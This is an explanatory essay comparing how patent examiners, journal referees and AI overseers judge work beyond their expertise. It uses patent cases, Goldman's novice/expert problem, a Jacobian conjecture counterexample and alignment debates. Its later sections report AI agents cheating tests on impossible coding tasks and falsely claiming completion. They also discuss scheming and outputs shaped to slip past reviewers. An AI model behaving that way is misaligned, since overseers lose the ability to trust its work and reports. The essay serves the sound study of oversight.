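# How evaluators judge novel work beyond their expertise: patent examination, peer review and the oversight of AI

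## What examiners and referees are asked to judge

Patent offices, scientific journals and research funders rely on people to judge whether new work deserves approval. A patent examiner decides whether to grant a patent for an invention. A referee is a researcher who advises an editor on a manuscript or a funder on a grant proposal. Here, "evaluator" means anyone in such a position, including a person who has to approve the output of an AI system. Evaluators often have to judge work that goes beyond what they know, because the work is new.

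Philip Bonzell, an examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), faced this difficulty in an application from the US Navy. The application described a craft that would reduce its own inertial mass and so move at extreme speed through air, water and space. The inventor, Salvatore Pais, had a doctorate and worked as an engineer at a Navy aircraft centre in Maryland. The War Zone's *Docs Show Navy Got ‘UFO’ Patent Granted* reconstructs the exchange from the patent office's file. Bonzell found that the craft would need a magnetic field of a billion teslas, comparable to those of the most magnetic stars, and the office rejected the application in March 2018. According to Eisner's *Did the Navy Try to Design Its Own UFO?*, the Navy's attorney replied that Bonzell "is not an active researcher, and is not on the frontline of science", unlike the peer reviewers who had approved Pais's papers.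 The Navy also submitted a letter from James Sheehy, chief technology officer of the Naval Aviation Enterprise, who vouched for the invention and warned that China was investing in the field.

The USPTO allowed the patent in October 2018 without giving a reason. Sheehy's letter is dated three months before the March rejection, so the file does not show why the office reversed itself. The Navy meanwhile spent three years and $508,000 testing the effect the craft depended on, and a spokesman told Eisner that the effect "could not be proven to exist". The physicists Eisner interviewed agreed with Bonzell, but Bonzell had the weaker qualifications on paper, and the attorney could point that out.

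### How a patent application is examined

A patent application has two main parts. The specification describes the invention and how to make and use it. The examiner judges the claims, which are numbered sentences that define what the patent would forbid others to do. For example, an applicant might claim a fishing lure containing a light that switches on in water.

The examiner first reads the specification and works out what each claim covers, then searches the prior art, which is everything already public that bears on whether the invention is new. Suppose a claim covers a fishing lure with a light and a water-activated switch. If one earlier document shows a lure with all of these features, the claim fails the novelty test. If one document shows a lure with a light and another shows a water-activated switch on a life jacket, the claim may still fail the non-obviousness test, because US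 law refuses a patent on anything that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. The examiner therefore has to work out what someone else would have found obvious at an earlier date, in a field the examiner may never have worked in. The application must also pass the enablement test by teaching a skilled person to make and use the lure without undue guesswork. The law excludes some subject matter, such as abstract ideas and laws of nature.

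The examiner sends the applicant a written decision, called the first office action, which in most cases rejects at least some claims. The applicant can argue against the rejection or amend the claims, for instance by narrowing one to a particular switch. The office calls its second decision final, but according to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025), an audit of USPTO for the US Senate, the applicant can pay to continue, or can appeal to a board within the office and then to the courts. Frakes and Wasserman point out that the law presumes an application meets the requirements when it arrives, so an examiner who runs out of time before building a case for rejection may grant the patent. A granted patent can last until 20 years after filing.

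Patent examiners have little time for each application. Frakes and Wasserman put the average at 19 hours, from first reading to last decision. GAO gives 20 hours, of which the search can take half. King, in *Patent Examination Procedures and Patent Quality*, found an average of 17.1 hours between 1985 and 1998, so the allowance has grown only modestly while the prior art has grown a great deal. According to USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), the standard allowance now runs from about 19 to about 35 hours depending on the technology. The office adjusts this for seniority, expecting 1.45 times the standard output from an examiner at the top grade and 0.55 times from one at the lowest. In testimony from March 2026, USPTO (2026) reported about 475,000 new applications in fiscal year 2025 and a backlog of 788,229 at the end of it. The new applications alone come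 to about 53 for each of the roughly 8,900 examiners GAO counted a year earlier.

The office has contractors classify each application by technology and route it to a group of examiners who specialise in that area. Even so, examiners in most of the focus groups that GAO held in 2024 said they had to examine technologies unfamiliar to them. One noted that CRISPR gene editing and mRNA technology had not been prevalent when they took their degree. Others described applications that combine so many technologies that no single examiner would know them all.

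### How journals and funders review

A manuscript goes to an editor, who may reject it without review. If the editor thinks it promising, two or three referees read it, usually anonymously and without pay, and report on the methods, the novelty and the importance of the result. They recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. Authors revise the manuscript and answer the reports, sometimes over several rounds, much as a patent applicant amends claims. Referees seldom repeat an experiment and often never see the raw data. The editor makes the decision, but may understand a specialised paper less well than any of the referees.

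A grant proposal describes work not yet done, so the evaluator judges the plan and the applicant's past record. Funders commonly convene a panel. At the US National Institutes of Health, a few members read each proposal closely and score it in advance. The panel then discusses the stronger proposals, and all members score them, including those who mostly listened. An advisory council reviews the results, and the institute's leadership decides what to fund.

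Patent examination has no quota, so every application that meets the legal standard can earn a patent. Funders, however, have limited budgets, and selective journals have limited space. A funder that can pay for only one proposal in five must turn down good ones, which makes it harder to say which decisions were mistakes.

### New, correct, important

All these evaluators judge some combination of whether the work is new, whether it is correct and whether it matters. Novelty makes each of these harder to judge in a different way.

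An evaluator can't fully establish that something is new, because no search can prove that nothing earlier matches it. A single matching document shows that an invention isn't new, but a search that finds nothing may mean only that the examiner looked in the wrong place. The more unusual the invention, the less likely it is that earlier authors used the same words for it. The amount of material to search is also growing. GAO counts more than 12 million issued US patents as of 2024, up from just under 9 million at the start of 2015, and foreign patents and the scientific literature add to that total.

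Correctness is hard to judge because evaluators mostly work from a written account. Hwang Woo-Suk, a South Korean scientist, claimed to have cloned human embryos and derived stem cells from them. *Science* published the work in 2004 and 2005 and retracted both papers in January 2006 because Hwang had faked some of the data (Shanks, *Hwang's Patented Fraud and New Questions about STAP Cells*, 2014). The USPTO nevertheless granted him a patent on a cloned stem cell line in February 2014. The examiner had at first objected that the application did not teach the technique. According to *USPTO Issues Patent to Fraud* (2014), a post on Patent Progress, a technology industry association's blog, the examiner dropped the objection after Hwang submitted an affidavit saying that he had carried out the steps and that they lay within ordinary skill. The office said in its defence that it works on an honour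 code and could not verify that every patented invention does what its maker claims (Medical Xpress, *Patent granted for work done by disgraced Hwang Woo-suk team*, 2014). The examiner could still have found the scandal by looking Hwang up, which the referees at *Science* could not have done when they read the papers.

An evaluator can also test a claim against accepted theory, but that test is least useful on the most original work. Pais filed another application, for a superconductor that works at room temperature. The War Zone's *Navy’s Advanced Aerospace Tech Boss Claims Key ‘UFO’ Patent Is Operable* reports that the examiner rejected it because the scientific community had not recognised or verified any such material. The Navy's attorney objected that the examiner had relied on "perceived mainstream science". The examiner's caution was sensible, since such claims have a long history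 of failure, but the same reasoning would have counted against the first person to make a real room-temperature superconductor. The examiner demanded substantial evidence that the invention works, but would then have to judge that evidence.

Patent examiners hardly consider importance. An invention must be useful but need not be valuable, and GAO criticised USPTO for not tracking the scientific or economic value of the patents it grants. The measures GAO suggests, such as how often later patents cite an earlier one, are available only years after the decision. Referees and grant panels have to judge importance directly and in advance.

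### Two kinds of error, and no answer key

An evaluator can make a wrongful approval, passing work that fails the standard, or a wrongful rejection, turning away work that meets it. Counting either kind of error requires the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict, which is usually missing in these institutions.

King explains why for patents, where a correct decision is the one a court would reach after a comprehensive review of the application. Courts rule on too few patents to show whether typical examiner decisions would hold up, and the patents they rule on differ from the rest. One reason the patent office gives, according to GAO, is that companies accused of infringement often pay for a licence when the patent looks strong and go to court when it looks weak. Rejections are even harder to check, because an abandoned application rarely gives anyone a reason to litigate. King writes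 only about patents, but the same reasoning applies to journals and funders. Other researchers test some published papers and ignore most, and nobody can observe what an unfunded project would have found. Researchers have found partial ways around this lack of evidence, but it still limits their estimates of how often examiners and referees err.

Even if an evaluator's error rate were known, how far to trust an approval would also depend on what people submit. In a made-up example, an evaluator who approves 90% of good work and 40% of bad work receives two different batches of 1,000 submissions.

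| | 700 good, 300 bad | 300 good, 700 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good work approved | 630 | 270 |
| Bad work approved | 120 | 280 |
| All approvals | 750 | 550 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 16% | 51% |
| Good work rejected | 70 | 30 |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 28% | 7% |

The evaluator is equally skilled in both columns, but about one approval in six is wrong with the better batch and more than half are wrong with the worse one. To bring the share of wrong approvals back to 16%, the evaluator would have to cut the approval rate for bad work from 40% to about 7%, which would take much more skill. The overall approval rate falls from 75% to 55%, so the evaluator seems stricter to an outsider who sees only that number, even though the approvals have become less reliable. Anything that makes weak submissions easier to produce can have this effect without any change in how people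 review.

### What a novice can go on

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can rationally decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that such trust is necessarily blind, since the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman answered that a layperson can lack those reasons and still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than the other's, and he listed five sources of such grounds.

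A novice can first look at the arguments themselves, though many of the statements in an expert's case are esoteric, Goldman's word for statements whose truth the novice cannot check. The novice can still see how each side responds to the other, and if one side rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some sign that the first has more expertise. Goldman warns that fluency is a poor guide, because coached witnesses and skilled debaters acquire it without the knowledge. The physicist Mark Gubrud made a similar complaint about Pais's applications. He told The War Zone that they sound plausible to people who "know what real physics sounds like, but don't understand much of it", a group that he thought probably includes most patent examiners.

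The novice can next ask how many other experts agree. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, that numbers can count for nothing. Let H be the disputed claim. When expert X endorses H, the novice should multiply the odds on H by this ratio:

P(X endorses H, if H is true) / P(X endorses H, if H is false)

If a second expert, Y, also endorses H, the novice should multiply again, by

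P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is false)

Suppose X endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. X's endorsement is then four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, so it raises even odds to 4 to 1. If Y is equally accurate and independently endorses the same claim, the odds rise to 16 to 1. But if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many others follow X in the same way. Y's endorsement adds some evidence if Y is even partly independent, as when Y hears X's reasons but looks for flaws that X missed.

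The third source is credentials and ratings from other experts. Goldman treats these as another kind of agreement, since they certify that a person has mastered what the certifiers believe. The fourth is interests and biases. He cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to spot.

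Goldman thinks the fifth source, track record, may be the best. A layperson cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day can check the prediction. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, and a layperson can learn this without becoming an astronomer. Once a few experts have proved themselves in this way, their judgement of colleagues and students carries weight too. The paper's conclusion is still mixed, because a novice often has no access to anyone's record. A 2024 reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that novices have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves, but rejects the problem as Goldman framed it.

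Goldman wrote about people such as jurors, not examiners or editors, but his scheme fits them with some changes. An editor with two conflicting referee reports is in almost exactly the position he describes. A referee is normally better off, as an expert who can check a colleague's claims against their own knowledge, but becomes more of a novice the further a paper lies from their field. A patent examiner has a harder task, because only one side brings experts and only the examiner argues against them.

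Bonzell's case shows that the five sources can take an examiner only part of the way. Sheehy worked for the applicant, and his doctorate was in physiological optics. The War Zone found that Pais's publications thank Sheehy for many hours of discussion of the concept, so he was hardly independent. The Navy's tests were unfinished, so there was no track record. An examiner who knew no physics could have discounted the letter on these grounds, but would have needed physics to decide whether the craft could work. Relying on track record also runs into the shortage that King describes, since evaluators can't be shown to have earned trust if nobody can score their past decisions.

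### The same problem with AI

AI systems now write proofs, software and research plans that the people responsible for approving them cannot fully assess. Scalable oversight means methods intended to let people supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. Few authors have compared this task directly with patent examination or peer review, and the comparison is loose in places. A developer can ask a system the same question a thousand times or retrain it, but an examiner can do neither with an inventor. Other parts of the comparison hold with little change. For example, agreement among several copies of one model may be no stronger evidence than agreement among Goldman's followers, because the copies are likely to share the same mistakes.

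There are three competing views of how much to expect from such evaluators. The first is that checking is easier than producing, so a competent evaluator can reliably judge work they could not have produced themselves. The second is that reviewers reward work that looks right, so the harder people or machines try to win approval, the less an approval means. The third is that light initial screening is enough as long as rivals, users and courts can later challenge the approvals that turn out to matter.

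## The view that checking is easier than producing

The best-known case for trusting limited evaluators comes from people who want AI systems to do AI safety research. Jan Leike, formerly at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, works on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike proposed that people need not solve the whole problem themselves. They could build a "minimal viable product", an AI system that does alignment research better than they can and is aligned well enough for them to use its work. People would then mostly judge research instead of producing it.

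The plan relies on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike asked what the best of a million alignment ideas from a future model would look like, an idea that would help only if someone could identify it. He also thought that approving a bad idea would do far more harm than rejecting a good one, because the system could produce another.

The earlier example shows how this could help. The evaluator approves 90% of good work and 40% of bad work, so with 300 good ideas and 700 bad ones, about half of the approvals are wrong. If three such evaluators judge every idea independently and an idea passes only when all three approve, 219 good ideas and 45 bad ones pass, and only 17% of approvals are wrong. The evaluators now reject 81 good ideas instead of 30, which is a small loss if ideas are easy to produce. As with Goldman's experts, the gain disappears if all three make the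 same mistakes.

Leike supports the principle with examples from many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Buyers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers can judge an employee's work in a fraction of the time it took to do. He notes that when buyers can't judge quality, markets fill with poor products, as with nutritional supplements, whose contents only a laboratory can check.

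Leike's example from research is an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which compared the decisions of separate reviewing committees on the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same ones. The real committees agreed more often than that, but their agreement doesn't show that either was right.

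Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued that verification is much easier than generation in almost every field of research and development. In theoretical computer science, he said, a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea that they could not have come up with. It is also far easier for physicists to confirm that general relativity explains the observations than it would have been for them to invent the theory. But he said that judging a machine-learning result often takes more than the paper contains, such as the code or an independent replication, and that software is easier to judge for someone who can run it, read clear explanations and see good tests.

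Critics replied that much of an expert's skill is knowing which questions to ask. A customer, for example, can see that a program works but not think to ask whether another programmer could maintain it. Christiano answered that checking can be difficult and still be easier than producing. That is a fair defence of the principle, but checking could take a tenth of the effort of producing and still be beyond the overseer.

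Christiano also considered people who set out to deceive. He thought a short evaluation is easier to fool than to satisfy honestly, but that as evaluations get longer and informed critics point out flaws, good work soon becomes the easier way to pass. Much of the disagreement with the second view, that review rewards what looks right, is about whether he is correct.

### Problems with quick checks

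Computer science has a precise version of the principle. Suppose a university must fit 200 exams into 10 time slots so that no student has two at once. Anyone can check a proposed timetable by going through the students one by one. But there are 10²⁰⁰ ways to assign the exams, and nobody knows a method that finds a workable timetable quickly in every case.

Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly belong to a class called NP, and those it can also solve quickly belong to P. "Quickly" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe, as Leike notes, that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

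The analogy applies only where a solution is defined exactly enough for a computer to test for one. The requirement that no student has two exams at once is exact enough, but the requirement that a plan keep an AI system safe is not. Even with an exact definition, a valid timetable proves that one exists, but if none exists, there may be no short way to show it. Patent examiners face a similar imbalance when they search the prior art.

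The principle fails for some tasks. Leike's examples include signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate, and encryption. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is hard to tell without the key whether a file contains one. He is also unsure whether the principle holds for computer code that is too risky to run. If the author may have hidden a flaw in the code, rewriting it could be easier than finding the flaw.

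### A counterexample anyone can check

In July 2026 mathematicians saw an unusually clear case of work that was hard to find and easy to check. It concerned the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial maps. A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant at any point is a single number calculated from how fast each output changes with each input. If it isn't zero at a point, no two inputs close to that point give the same output.

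The conjecture is that if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the map never gives two inputs the same output, and another polynomial map can undo it. With one variable this is easy to prove, because the only maps that meet the condition are straight lines such as 3x + 2.

To refute the conjecture, someone needed only one map that meets the condition and sends two inputs to the same output. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted one on X on 20 July 2026, having found it with the company's AI model Fable. As Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* relates, he announced it very casually. The map takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns these three:

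(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The first part of the check is arithmetic. At x = 0, y = 0, z = −1/4, the outputs are −1/4, 0 and 0. At x = 1, y = −3/2, z = 13/2, both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2. The first output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The two inputs therefore give the same output, as does a third input, x = −1, y = 3/2, z = 13/2.

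The second part is to calculate the determinant. Wherever x and y are both zero, the nine rates of change form this table:

| | Change with x | Change with y | Change with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second output | 3z | 1 | 0 |
| Third output | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Its determinant is −2 for any value of z. The checker shows that it is −2 everywhere by multiplying out the general formula and confirming that every term containing x, y or z cancels. The calculation is tedious by hand but needs only school algebra and the rules for derivatives and determinants, and software can do it almost instantly.

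The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. Finding the map was harder. The determinant of a map like this could contain terms up to degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients must be zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the three polynomials that make up a map have only 360 to adjust. Tao therefore thought it highly unlikely that anyone could find such a map by brute force.

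Mathematicians worked out a geometric explanation only afterwards. Most cubic polynomials (in the two-variable form that Tao uses) split into three different linear factors. Such a cubic can therefore be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic in three ways, one for each choice of linear factor. So three different pairs give the same product, even though nearby pairs give different products. The counterexample restricts this multiplication to a suitable three-dimensional slice. Tao still lacked a fully satisfying geometric reason why that slice works. Checking the result did not require one, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formally written proof.

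An earlier episode shows how much the ease of checking depends on the form of the work. In 2004 the algebraist Mel Hochster announced that another mathematician had proved the Jacobian conjecture for two variables. He reported spending about 100 hours checking every detail and concluded, "It is correct" (message forwarded by Agol, 2004, in *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*). He knew the risk, because at least five incorrect proofs had already been published. According to *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*, Wikipedia's discussion page for its article, the new proof also had a flaw, which its author was still trying to repair over a year later. The two-variable case remains open. Hochster was an expert acting in good faith, with far more time than any patent examiner gets, but he had to judge a long argument in which any step could be wrong.

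### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike now distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as checking a counterexample, has clear criteria for success on which experts agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding which research question deserves a year's work, lacks such criteria. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) singles out fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of them is also systematically flawed. Systematic error is a separate problem from disagreement, because people can disagree about a task without all erring in the same direction.

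AI systems have already done well on a research problem with a clear measure of success. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment on training a strong model with a weaker model as its teacher. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovered. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap. A group of AI agents then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The researchers could compare methods by their scores, without judging each idea on its merits.

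But Leike wrote the same month that "most alignment research is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. Anthropic chose this problem partly for that reason, since better ways of learning from weak teachers might let AI systems work on fuzzier problems that people can supervise only weakly. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though his team's scalable oversight work had focused on them for much of 2025. He was still more optimistic than he had ever been. Researchers had found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment, and he expected people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher. He called the problem unsolved for systems well beyond that level.

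Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how often experienced researchers agree on a fuzzy task, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. They estimated human agreement at 77% on 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The AI model Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. The human figure probably overstates agreement in ordinary review, because the researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores and the benchmark kept only judgements they felt strongly about. It still suggests that researchers share some sense of what a good proposal looks like, but not that the proposals they prefer would succeed.

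### Judging the work or how it came about

In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow its claims, or can look into the authors' reputation and the peer review it went through. Most evaluators do some of both. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence, because such a suspect could easily make it up.

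Leike argues that if people can't recognise good alignment research, human researchers face the same problem, since nobody could tell when one of them had found a solution. Carlsmith replies that people judging a colleague's research usually also have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do good work. Evaluators may not have that evidence about an AI system, so they would need to judge its output more strictly.

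Patent examiners and referees also judge both the output and the process that produced it, though Carlsmith does not discuss them in these terms. An examiner who compares claims with prior art is judging the output. Sheehy's letter for the Navy and Hwang's affidavit were mostly evidence about the process.

Carlsmith thinks some kinds of alignment research are easier for people to evaluate than others. The easiest is research that aims to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks. Next is what he calls normal science, in which researchers run experiments, interpret the results and test predictions. He includes mathematics in this category because it has strong methods of checking. Much alignment research is normal science, such as experiments on whether training a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly elsewhere, and these experiments run at computer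 speed. He expects people to judge such work about as well as they judge physics or biology.

Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. This includes philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and overall arguments that an AI system is safe. He defines the category by how people can check the work, not by how original it is. He therefore excludes Einstein's relativity, a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions.

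Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve evaluation of the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. They could also train a model on problems they can judge and test it on harder ones they can still judge, to estimate how it will behave on problems they can't. Both methods assume that the model isn't deliberately behaving well during the tests.

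### Rewards from results and rewards from peers

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has compared how science rewards progress with how developers train AI. Science rewards ideas that solve practical problems or correctly predict the results of experiments. Hubinger likens this to reinforcement learning on results, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a correct answer. Scientists also gain status when peers review their work favourably, which he likens to training a model against a grader, often another model that has learned to predict what people prefer.

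He trusts outcomes more than peer judgement. Peer judgement works in mathematics, where others can check progress easily, though even there researchers can exaggerate a result's importance. In fields with a replication crisis, he argues, the pressure to impress reviewers taught researchers to keep trying analyses until a result looked significant. He credits most good science to people who wanted to solve a problem and shared what they found, including their failures.

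Rewarding people for outcomes also has limits. Outcomes come late, and Hubinger notes that this approach rewards people for discovering something but not for telling others about it. He thinks markets help with the delay, because investors will back an idea before its results are in. Patent law deals with secrecy by requiring inventors to disclose how an invention works in return for protection. But an examiner decides whether to grant the patent, usually before seeing any outcome.

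### What the view predicts for patents and journals

Leike and Christiano's argument has consequences for patent offices, though neither set out to explain them. If it is right, examiners and referees should make many mistakes but still sort work much better than chance. The work they approve should be better on average than the work they reject, and two panels that judge the same submissions separately should agree more often than they would by chance, given their approval rates. An office could fit these predictions and still grant many bad patents.

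The view also implies that some decisions should be more reliable than others. When an examiner finds one earlier document that contains every feature of a claim, anyone can compare the two, just as anyone can check the Jacobian counterexample. These rejections should usually be right, and most mistakes about novelty should be approvals where the examiner missed a document. Non-obviousness is a fuzzier standard, so examiners should disagree about it more. Referees should likewise agree more about whether a proof holds or a method suits the question than about how much the result matters.

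If the view is right, evaluators should also judge work better when they have more time, or can see the data and run the code. If extra hours did not improve examiners' decisions, or if rejected papers later proved as good as accepted ones, that would be strong evidence against the view.

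## The view that review rewards what looks right

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI system will fail mainly because they can't recognise bad work. His 2023 essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* opens with a comedy video in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert can't convince the client that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks people who outsource alignment research would be in the client's position, because they would be asking for work they can't do themselves. A more capable expert would help little, since the client doesn't know what to ask for or what is possible.

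The client also has to choose the expert. Wentworth argues that it takes some expertise to tell real experts from charlatans and from people who are confidently wrong. He borrows an example from the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who said that people without taste can't hire a great designer, because they can't judge a portfolio and awards mostly follow fashion. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth argues that money doesn't solve the problem. He imagines that someone knows how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer. Jeff Bezos could pay that person, but couldn't pick them out from the thousands who wrongly believe they know how. Similarly, an AI developer choosing which behaviour to reinforce can't reliably reward expert reasoning if they can't tell it from an imitation.

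In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague examines the model's internals and reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and trusts the answer. The finding is correct, but a model that is only predicting text isn't assessing the plan, so its answer doesn't show whether people will be happy with the results. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler. People who don't know they have failed can't improve by trial and error.

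Wentworth proposes that the buyers learn more about alignment themselves, and he thinks even partial knowledge helps. A reviewer replied beneath the essay that Wentworth hadn't fully answered the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. If that principle were mostly false, the reviewer argued, someone who had really solved alignment would be no better at persuading others than someone with a wrong solution, which would be strange. This is a good reason to think evaluators have some advantage. *Training AI to do alignment research* accepts the advantage but suggests it may be small. It gives the example of Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. In 2021, people who followed the subject were still confused about which of them was right.

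### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Wentworth's client may at least be dealing with an honest expert. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute add that training may shape the expert's work to get past the client. They consider a plan in which AI agents research how to align the next, more capable agent. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They assume the agents doing the research aren't scheming, and ask whether the assessment could still be badly wrong.

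The argument starts from fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, for example, but nearly everyone can recognise one. Judging a scientific theory can be much harder. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it, until the Michelson-Morley experiment and Einstein's special relativity forced them to give it up.

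Alignment researchers face a similar difficulty in interpreting their tests. They can't safely give an AI system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they rely on observable proxies for what they care about, such as scores on honesty tests. Someone must then judge how well a good score predicts behaviour elsewhere. If people judge this badly, an agent trained on their verdicts will learn their mistakes.

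Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find AI agents' errors harder to spot than human ones. The most important is optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly developers have selected or trained outputs to win approval. Training removes the mistakes that people notice, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers are worst at spotting. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested, and a reviewer might not think to check file names.

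Another reason is that agents sharing weights and training data are likely to make the same errors. They can also produce so much research that people have to review it quickly and can't see how one result depends on another. Finally, research on aligning systems far beyond human level may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

These reasons differ in strength. An unfamiliar mistake may be easy to catch once reviewers know about it, and if agents all make the same mistake, a reviewer who finds it once can look for it everywhere. Optimisation pressure is harder to counter because each correction can teach the system to avoid only the errors that reviewers have found. The paper reports that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, while GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Both models are from spring 2026. Models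 therefore do produce false successes, but the paper concedes that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

### How much of a high score is error

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of selection. Suppose an evaluator gives each output a score equal to its true quality plus an error unrelated to that quality. Quality and error each follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

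The variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation) is 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best-scoring output therefore scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. On average, the share of that score that reflects quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

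This is 1 / (1 + 1), or one half. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, its variance is 4, and the share falls to 1 / (1 + 4), or one fifth, with error making up the rest.

| Outputs to choose from | Standard deviation of the error | Winner's average score | Part that is quality | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

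The evaluator is equally skilled in the first two rows. With more outputs to choose from, the top-scoring one is better, but the evaluator also overrates it by more. Someone who trusts a score of 4.6 will be badly disappointed, although the evaluator's scores are right on average across all 1,000 outputs.

Selection still helps in this example, which supports the first view. From the 1,000 outputs, a flawless evaluator would pick one with a quality of 3.2, while the noisy evaluator picks one with a quality of 2.3. If the noisy evaluator could choose from a million outputs, as Leike imagined, the winner would score about 6.9 and have a quality of about 3.4, which is better than the flawless evaluator's choice from 1,000. On these assumptions, a large enough supply of ideas makes up for mediocre judgement, as long as people discount the winning score.

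The result changes if the evaluator has a blind spot. Suppose ten of the 1,000 outputs have a feature that adds 5 points to the score, whatever their quality. The winner will almost always be one of those ten. On average, it will score about 7.2, but its quality will be only 1.1, no better than the best-scoring of ten ordinary outputs. A developer who trained on these scores would make the feature more common, and if producing it lowered quality, scores could rise while quality fell.

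### Combining results that share an assumption

A safety assessment could be wrong even if reviewers caught every error in the individual papers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Someone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident.

Suppose each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, multiplying the ratios as Goldman does raises the odds that the agent is safe from even to 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that it is unsafe. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is false, in which case an unsafe agent would produce the same results as a safe one. The odds are then only about 10 to 1, which leaves about a 9% chance that the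 agent is unsafe. A hundred more papers built on the same theory would hardly lower that chance.

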